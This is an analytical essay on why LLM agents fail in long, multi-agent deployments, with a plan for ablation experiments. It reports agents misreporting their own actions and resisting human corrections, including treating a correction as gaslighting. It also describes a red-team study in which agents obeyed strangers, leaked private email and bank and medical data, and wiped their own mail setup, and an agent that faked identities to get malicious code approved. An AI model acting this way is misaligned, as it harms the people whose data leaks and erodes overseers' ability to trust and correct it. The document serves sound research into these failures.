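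A group is also harder to correct than one agent. If an agent deletes a false note 70% of the time when a person corrects it, four agents acting independently will all delete it only 24% of the time (0.7^4), and any agent that keeps the note can pass it on again. On day 73, the director told the agents that some sign-up responses they believed lost had never existed, and that one agent had probably hallucinated them before all the agents recorded the claim. According to the log, the agents were searching for the 93 contacts on day 63. If the lost responses were these same contacts described differently, the agents' belief in them outlasted the four-day search.

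People in the chat did not cause this failure, and their corrections took days to work. Kozobarich reports what seems to be a separate case, in which agents spent a day searching for an invented document and interpreted a human correction as gaslighting. An agent-written history of the Village later praised the agents for trusting their "collective experience".

### What the Village's reruns can tell

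Tekofsky reports that the organisers have given a few of the Village's goals to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group. The group may still have made a difference to the contact list, because a comparison of final results could easily miss a failure of that size. The agents lost eight hours and still brought 23 people to a park. The organisers' rerun of the gaming contest without shared messages isolated copying between agents, but no agent in the rerun could invent a game that the others then had to look for.

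Neither experiment reran the event. The most useful rerun would give the same goal to o3 alone, to o3 with three colleagues, and to the four agents without a shared chat. o3 tended to forget that its data was fake, so it might have searched for its own list for days even without colleagues. In that case, agreement among the agents would explain why the failure took up four agents' time but not why it lasted.

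The Village organised another event in June 2026, with newer models. AI Digest's *Organise an event!*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that may contain errors, mentions no invented list. But the organisers had also given these agents $1,000 and a week of help from an experienced event planner who could make calls, whereas o3 had invented a budget and a phone. The newer agents may have been more truthful, or they may have had less need to invent resources.

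The newer models could still invent things. During the event, an attendee held a coat hanger up to the camera. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified it as a utility knife, GPT-5.5 as cloth or a strap, and Claude Opus 4.8 as a blank white rectangle. The three agents shared a chat room and still disagreed, perhaps because each had its own image, however poor. By contrast, only o3 could claim to have seen the 93 names, so the other agents had only its account to rely on.

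### An outsider, a full mailbox and real access

Shared belief played a smaller part in Agents of Chaos, where failures usually started with a request from a person. Shapira and colleagues drew the twenty researchers from their own lab and from interested collaborators, and gave them two weeks to break the six agents. Each agent had command-line access, an email account and stored notes. Its owner had set it up and kept administrative control, but everyone else, the non-owners, could also write to it.

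The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. They did not try to estimate how often the agents failed, since one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. The table lists what four of the cases involved.

| What happened | Outsider | Stored state | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent disabled its own email client | A non-owner with a secret | An email about the secret | Control of its mail set-up |
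| An agent handed over 124 email records | A non-owner who asked for them | Other people's email | Access to the mailbox |
| An agent disclosed an owner's bank and medical details | A non-owner who asked for emails | Personal data in the mailbox | Access to the mailbox |
| Two agents replied to each other for an hour | A non-owner who arranged it | Scheduled jobs | The right to schedule jobs |

The second and third cases needed all three features together. Without the outsider, nobody would have asked. If the mailbox had been empty, the agent would have had nothing to disclose, and without access it could at most have made something up. A sandboxed test whose only user is the owner can't produce this failure, however many times it runs.

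The failure required neither real data nor two weeks. In the third case, the agent disclosed the owner's personal details even though the researchers had invented him and planted the details in the mailbox. According to the log dates, each disclosure happened within a single day. A sandbox with a fake mailbox and two simulated people, one of them the owner, would probably be enough to reproduce the agent's decision. Real permissions mainly affect the damage that follows.

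The model may also have mattered, since all four cases in the table involved agents running on Kimi K2.5. The two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 also carried out most of the tasks that a non-owner gave them, so that weakness wasn't specific to Kimi. But Shapira and colleagues did not repeat any of the four cases with Claude.

The scaffold also contributed to the first case. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, and after repeated requests from the non-owner it reset its whole local mail setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website and had to reinstall the mail software. An easy test would be to give a copy of the agent a tool for deleting single emails. If the copy deleted only that email, the missing tool would explain why the response was so drastic, but not why the agent followed a stranger's orders.

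The last case in the table began as a mistaken diagnosis. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The researchers then tried four ways to create a loop on purpose. In the first, an agent with a monitoring job stopped after about three minutes. In the second, an agent left two background programs running with no end point. In the third, two agents asked to compare notes stopped after about six minutes, during which one mistook its own messages for those of a twin. In the fourth, two agents with a standing instruction to answer each other continued for about an hour, then ended the arrangement themselves.

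These attempts are close to a small experiment, because the long conversation occurred only when there was both a second agent and a standing instruction. But each was a single run, so the difference between six minutes and an hour could be partly due to chance.

### Eternal transcendence

In Project Vend, Anthropic required the shopkeeper agent to report to a chief-executive agent, Seymour Cash, in a Slack channel of their own, so the two had a standing reason to write to each other. Staff sometimes woke up to find that they had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes in which revenue had supposedly grown from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline". The shopkeeper answered in the same style.

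A footnote in Anthropic's account points to a similar drift in a test without a shop. For the Claude 4 system card, a document published with the model's release, Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them a minimal opening instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved to cosmic unity, spiritual language, strings of emoji or silence. In an analysis of 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them, about 54 times each on average.

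In a variation of this test, the copies could end the conversation at any time, and they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase. When Anthropic gave the model a specific task or role in automated safety tests, it still drifted into the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions, so a job makes the drift much rarer but doesn't prevent it. If the two shop agents had a 13% chance of drifting each night, they would have about a 50% chance of drifting at least once in five nights. This is only a rough estimate, because a night in the shop could contain far more than 50 turns.

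Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes the older models' typical ending as long runs of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, which fits Cash's messages well. The resemblance might be superficial, since the shop's messages were about sales and the copies in the test talked about consciousness. But the shop may have supplied only the vocabulary, and the drift may have come from two copies talking to each other.

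The explanation for the night-long exchanges also depends on which model the shop was using. That later system card reports the same test on several generations of Claude, with 200 conversations for each model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of those between copies of Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Phase two of Project Vend ran on Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic does not date the exchanges. Two copies and an open channel would probably be enough to explain them on Sonnet 4.0, but on Sonnet 4.5 something else in the shop must have contributed. Anthropic credits "more aggressive prompting" with stopping the exchanges, but if they stopped around the time of the upgrade, the new model may be part of the reason.

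Newer models don't necessarily end their conversations in ways that are more useful to an owner who pays for every message. In the same test, 66% of Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Opus 4.6's shrank to exchanges of single emoji. Among Mythos Preview's conversations, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the two copies couldn't finish. Some pairs began by inventing a small task for themselves but dropped it within a few turns.

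The time of day may have mattered in the shop. While the customers slept, each agent presumably received little except the other's messages, so the channel resembled Anthropic's test more than a business. The absence of people would then be part of the cause. Testers could check this by copying the two agents as they were on the evening of one of these exchanges and letting the copies continue. One group of pairs would get nothing from outside, a second would get a customer's message every hour, and a third would have a way to close the conversation. If the second and third groups mostly stayed on business, the owner could use a timer to fix the problem.

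A pair of agents with a task can also escalate quickly. Kozobarich describes Village agents brainstorming what to ask a human to do in the physical world. In five minutes of praising and expanding one another's ideas, they turned a scavenger hunt into a worldwide network of time capsules with an activation across 24 time zones. In an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, agents had to write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating the process than making policy.

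### Cutting a failure down

The three cases suggest a procedure for a failure that may have several causes.

1. Define the failure so that a program can count it. For the contact list, this could be any search for the list more than an hour after a person has said that it doesn't exist.
2. Run the full set-up, from saved copies if possible, often enough to estimate how frequently the failure appears.
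3. Remove one ingredient and run the set-up again. If the failure still appears about as often, leave that ingredient out. If it disappears, put the ingredient back and try another. Stop when nothing more can go.
4. Rebuild the failure from the ingredients that are left. Test each one alone, then each pair, then all of them.

The ingredients should include things that aren't features of the open setting, such as the model, a missing tool or a second agent. For the contact list, a tester might start with six: o3, its colleagues, the notes, the chat history, the empty file and the people in the chat. At 20 runs each, the full set-up and six removals take 140 runs. If that narrows the list to three, testing all eight combinations takes at most another 160, for a total of 300. Testing every combination of the original six would take 1,280.

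Removing an ingredient shows whether it matters when the others are present, but not whether it does anything without them, which the fourth step tests. The false notes in the two-by-two example did nothing on their own. In the mailbox cases, no pair of ingredients would cause a failure, but all three together would. A tester who restored pairs without first cutting down the full set might conclude that the breach couldn't be reproduced.

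Rare failures complicate the third step, because one can seem to disappear by luck. A failure that occurs in 5% of runs will be absent from all 20 runs 36% of the time. One remedy is to split the failure into stages. The tester can put o3's message about the invented list in the chat at the start of every run, then study how the claim spreads and how long it lasts. Measuring how often o3 invents such a list takes a separate test, but that test needs only one agent and one session.

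Duplicate causes make the result depend on the order of removal. If the notes and the chat history can each preserve the list, whichever the tester removes first looks harmless, and the other then looks essential. Repeating the third step in reverse order would reveal this, because a different set of ingredients would remain.

A failure that needs three features at once is easier to repair, because removing any one of them prevents it. The owner of an agent that discloses email could stop strangers from contacting it (as OpenClaw's security recommendations advise), keep private messages out of its mailbox, or limit which messages it can open for each person. The first option would make the agent useless for customer service, so a shop would probably choose the third.

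## A worked diagnosis of the shopkeeper that claimed to be human

The phase-one shopkeeper's claim to be human is hard to diagnose with these methods because it happened only once and nobody seems to have tried to reproduce it. The agent had been managing the office shop for more than two weeks by then. Anthropic admits that "we do not understand what exactly triggered the identity confusion".

### From Sarah to the blazer

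On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. No one named Sarah worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

Lewis-Kraus's *New Yorker* article *What Is Claude?* includes emails that Anthropic's account leaves out. After several customers complained about unfulfilled orders, the agent wrote to the management of Andon Labs about the "unprofessional language and tone" of an employee assigned to help it. It also claimed to have phoned the company's main office to complain, although it had no tool for making calls. Axel Backlund, one of the founders, answered that it seemed to have hallucinated the call and that the company didn't have a main office. The agent replied that it distinctly recalled visiting the headquarters at 742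 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. Anthropic dates this claim to the night after 31 March and adds that the supposed purpose of the visit was to sign the first contract.

The next morning, the agent said it would deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or make deliveries. The agent then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, who probably never saw them because the agent's email tool could not send real email. Eventually it noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting, which never took place, in which security staff told it that it had been modified to believe it was a real person, as a joke. The agent gave this explanation to the employees, stopped claiming to be human and kept running the shop until 17 April.

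The inventions became less plausible. An agent on Slack could in principle have talked to Sarah, but it would have needed a phone for the call and a body for the visit. The claims to be human may therefore have had a different cause from the first invention. Lewis-Kraus gives no dates and doesn't mention Sarah, so without the log it is unclear whether the customers complained before or after that first invention.

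The agent's notes, its instructions and the real money were there every day, so none of them alone can explain why the episode began on 31 March and not ten days earlier, though they may have raised the risk throughout the run. The staff's denials and the approach of 1 April were specific to those two days. There may also have been no trigger, because a model's output is partly random and can occasionally include an invented claim even when nothing in the input is unusual.

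### Length of the run and the notes

Anthropic presents the episode as an example of how unpredictable models can be "in long-context settings". The date of the episode is no evidence for or against this. A single episode would have had a 2.8% chance of starting on 31 March, the 19th of the run's 36 calendar days, if the daily risk had been constant, and a 2.9% chance if the risk had grown in proportion to the day number.

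The scaffold is better evidence. In Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with the founders of Andon Labs, they recall building phase one from almost the same code as Vending-Bench, replacing only the simulated parts. If the shop kept that benchmark's sliding window of recent history, the model's context probably stopped growing well before 31 March. The founders think very full context windows made models of that period break down, as in Vending-Bench. A full window may therefore have made a breakdown more likely, but it would have been full on many other days too.

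Controlled studies have found that a model's personality can change within a single conversation. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) measured how far nine models' patterns of interaction shifted during long conversations on personal themes. Larger models drifted more, and giving a model a persona did not reliably reduce the drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. The shopkeeper probably exceeded eight rounds on its first day. Neither result involves a model claiming to have a body, so they don't show how often that happens, but they make it less likely that identity drift has to take weeks.

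An earlier note mentioning Sarah could have started the episode. Anthropic mentions no such entry, though a quick search of the notes for her name would settle it. The notes more clearly played a part at the end, when the agent's false record of a meeting with security correctly implied that the agent was not a person. If the agent reread that record in later sessions, it may have helped prevent another episode, and the uneventful last 16 days would then be weak evidence about the risk from runtime.

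Sarah may also have come from the number of conversations the agent was handling at once. According to the founders, a single agent had to jump between parallel Slack threads in phase one, and in phase two the threads got separate branches with more specialised contexts. An agent that reads ten conversations mixed together could easily attribute a remark to the wrong person, or to someone who doesn't exist.

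### What the instructions said

The instructions called the agent "the owner of a vending machine" and gave it a name, an email address and a "home office", details that usually belong to a person. They also correctly described it as a digital agent and stated that the humans at Andon Labs could do physical work for it.

Such a role can change how models describe themselves. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked models to explain their expertise, without asking directly whether they were AI. Models given no role, or the role of an AI assistant, mentioned being AI in at least 99.8% of responses. With a professional role, the figure fell to 36.2% and varied widely between roles. But not mentioning that it is an AI is a much smaller failure for a model than claiming to wear a tie. The shopkeeper had also been in its role for 18 days without any known claim of this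 kind, so the role was at most a contributing condition.

Anthropic also points to deceptions in the setup, such as telling the agent that Slack was email, and reports that the agent discovered some of them. An agent that finds one of its instructions to be false has some reason to doubt others, such as the line saying it is a digital agent. But Anthropic doesn't say when the discovery happened, and if it came after the agent invented Sarah, it can't have been the trigger. Distrust of the setup would also explain the agent's threat to replace Andon Labs better than its claim about wearing a blazer.

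Money is the weakest candidate for the cause. The bankruptcy warning was in the instructions from the first day, and the known exchanges are about restocking and late orders, not the balance. Lewis-Kraus reports that a sale of tungsten cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17% in one day, but that happened in April, after the inventions had begun.

### Contradictions from staff

The staff's denials are the best-supported cause of the escalation. When Backlund denied the phone call, the agent answered with a claim that could only be true if it had a body. A language model continues the text it has, and by then the text included the agent's statement that it had phoned and an accusation that it had made up the call. It could withdraw the statement or defend it, and defending it required more detail.

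Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, offer a possible mechanism. They prompted three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, collected 1,200 responses per character, and recorded the networks' internal activity. In all three models, the main difference between characters was how much they resembled the model's default assistant. Without any adjustment, models given a role such as lawyer typically played it while still calling themselves language models. When Lu and colleagues shifted the activity slightly away from the assistant, the models became more willing to take on another identity completely. Larger shifts often produced a mystical, theatrical style, which recalls the "eternal transcendence" messages of phase two.

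They also tracked the same measure during conversations. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to the assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and demands to reflect on their own processes moved them away from it. Telling an agent that it has hallucinated a phone call demands that kind of reflection. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites a finding by Baltaji and colleagues that instructions encouraging debate made personas less stable in groups of agents.

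The denials can't explain everything, because the agent invented Sarah before any denial that Anthropic describes. Staff also contradicted the agent about discounts and Coke Zero without provoking claims to be human, although those disputes concerned its decisions, not its past. The agent contacted security, and eventually recovered, after employees questioned its claim about the blazer. Contradiction may therefore have helped to end the claims, even if it also prompted them.

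### The first of April

The episode's overlap with April Fool's Day is suspicious. An episode touching two days and starting at random during the run would have included 1 April about 6% of the time. Models learn from text in which strange announcements cluster on that date, so the date alone might have made playful fiction more likely, even if the model never wrote down a plan to play a joke.

The main objection to blaming the date is that the agent invented Sarah on 31 March. However, computers often keep time in UTC, and 1 April UTC began at 5 p.m. on 31 March in San Francisco. Anthropic says only that the invention happened in the afternoon. If the scaffold used UTC, a late-afternoon message could already have carried the new date, and the log would show whether it did. Anthropic states that no part of the episode was a joke but doesn't explain how it knows. The emails to security look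 more like confusion than a prank. The date had a clearer effect on the recovery, because it gave the agent a way to explain both why it had claimed to be human and why it stopped.

### The same claims without a shop

Some agents that weren't running a shop have also mistaken themselves for humans. Agents in the AI Village planned to attend events in person and, Tekofsky mentions, experiments too. The organisers had closed the chat before the Village's experiment goal began, so nobody from outside was there to encourage or contradict the agents in that case. Tekofsky doesn't say how often this happened or which agents did it. The Village agents also had long runtimes and lasting memory, so their example can't rule out those features as causes.

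*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites a case that comes closer to doing so. Chowdhury and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made mistakes while physically using it, such as miscopying a number from the screen. Marks and colleagues attribute such claims, and the blazer, to how developers train models. A model first learns to continue text by many kinds of people and characters. Further training then turns one of these characters into a helpful assistant, which still draws on the human ones. For example, when asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology".

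This explains why an agent's inventions take a human form. It also suggests that an owner's angry emails to a contractor are dangerous text for a model to continue, because humans wrote nearly all the examples it learned from. It doesn't explain why the episode began on 31 March, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

Most likely, the model had a slight but persistent tendency to invent human experiences, and a claim it invented about restocking grew when staff disputed it. The date probably helped to end the episode and may have helped to start it. The evidence for ranking the causes this way is thin, and a few lines of the log could overturn the ranking.

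### Whether newer models do it

Anthropic's report on phase two mentions the claim to be human only as a past event. Phase one had one such episode in 35 days. At that rate, months without another would be unlikely, so the absence is some evidence of improvement. But the new models came with new instructions and tools, and the founders of Andon Labs say they are probably missing some things in the logs. Agents can also be wrong about their situation without believing they are human. The AI Village's later agents, for example, tended to mistake real life for a test.

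Some agents in 2026 have described themselves accurately over much longer runs. ColonistOne, an agent that runs on a Claude Opus model, promotes a social network for AI agents. It has worked since February and keeps about 460 memory notes. When Hindustan Times' *Strange new world* asked it in October to define itself, it answered "a piece of software with a name, a job and a public record". Eight months and hundreds of notes were not enough to make it claim to be human. But its job depends on its being an AI, and a direct question makes an accurate answer easier.

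Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails* describes an agent called Isabella Cognita that told a researcher it ran on Claude Opus 5. This is weaker evidence, because an agent that passed as human would never appear in such an article. Newer models also sometimes pretend on purpose, not because they are confused about what they are. Liu and Gold's (2026) *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* reports that an agent in a British government test created several fake identities to get malicious code approved.

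### Testing copies of the shopkeeper

An experiment would start from two saved states, one from just before the agent first mentioned Sarah and one from just after Backlund denied the phone call. The founders recall that the phase-one code made the agent hard to restart, so Andon Labs may have to rebuild both states from the instructions, the notes as they stood at the time and the most recent messages. It should also check which model the agent used, because Anthropic names Claude Sonnet 3.7 but one founder remembered it as 3.5.

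Before running any copies, Anthropic could feed the recorded log back through the model and measure, turn by turn, how closely its internal activity resembles that of its default assistant, as Lu and colleagues did with open-weight models. A gradual decline over many days would point to the notes or the length of the run. A sudden drop after the first denial would point to contradiction, and a drop at midnight UTC would point to the date. This method takes little compute, but it would show only the timing of the change, and nobody seems to have tried it on a long log of tool calls from running a shop.

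The next step is to continue 50 unchanged copies from each state for one simulated day. A person or a simulated user would play the staff and customers from a script, and politely deny each invented event once. The main measure would be whether a copy claims to have done, or to be about to do, something that requires a body. *SPASM* (2026) describes a useful second measure, in which a separate call before each turn gives the same model the same history and a fixed set of questions, such as whether it can come to the office. The answers stay out of the main run. A program could label all the responses if people checked a sample. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested models under instructions ranging from a simple human persona to an order to hide being AI, and reports a hand check of its labels on 200 responses.

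If the late copies often claim to be human and the early ones almost never do, the agent's invention of Sarah was probably a rare accident that the exchange with staff made worse. If the early copies often do it too, something in the shop was already wrong before that. If neither group does it, the rate from these states could still be as high as 6%, and the cause may be too expensive to find.

If the late copies fail often enough, the next runs would change one thing at a time. Running 50 copies for each change would be enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 40% to about 15%.

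| Change to the late state | If claims to be human become much rarer | If they stay as common |
|---|---|---|
| Move every date two weeks later | The date contributed | 1 April was a coincidence |
| Replace the denial with "Thanks, I'll look into it" | Contradiction drove the escalation | The agent escalates without being challenged |
| Keep the instructions and the phone-call exchange, replace the rest with harmless text | The older notes or history contributed | A fresh agent could do the same |
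| Say truthfully that it uses Slack and that Andon Labs is the wholesaler | The deception contributed | The deception was incidental |
| Call it software that manages a shop, with no "owner" or "home office" | The role contributed | The role was harmless here |
| Remove the bankruptcy warning and show a large balance | Money contributed | Money can be set aside |

If the date and the denial were each enough to cause the failure, these comparisons would detect neither cause. The last runs would therefore start from a quiet day, such as 21 March, and add the date, the phone-call exchange, both or neither, again with 50 copies each. If the agent claimed to be human only when both were present, a test on an ordinary date or with an agreeable simulated user would have missed the failure.

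The whole plan takes 600 runs. Another 50 would continue from the late state with a newer model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the newer model retracted its claim about the phone call in almost every run, it would probably have recovered where the old one got worse. If it defended the claim, phase two's clean record would be partly due to the agent never having been in the same position. Because the newer model would be continuing an older model's words, a second group of runs should start from a version of the history in which a customer, not the model, makes the claim about the invented call.
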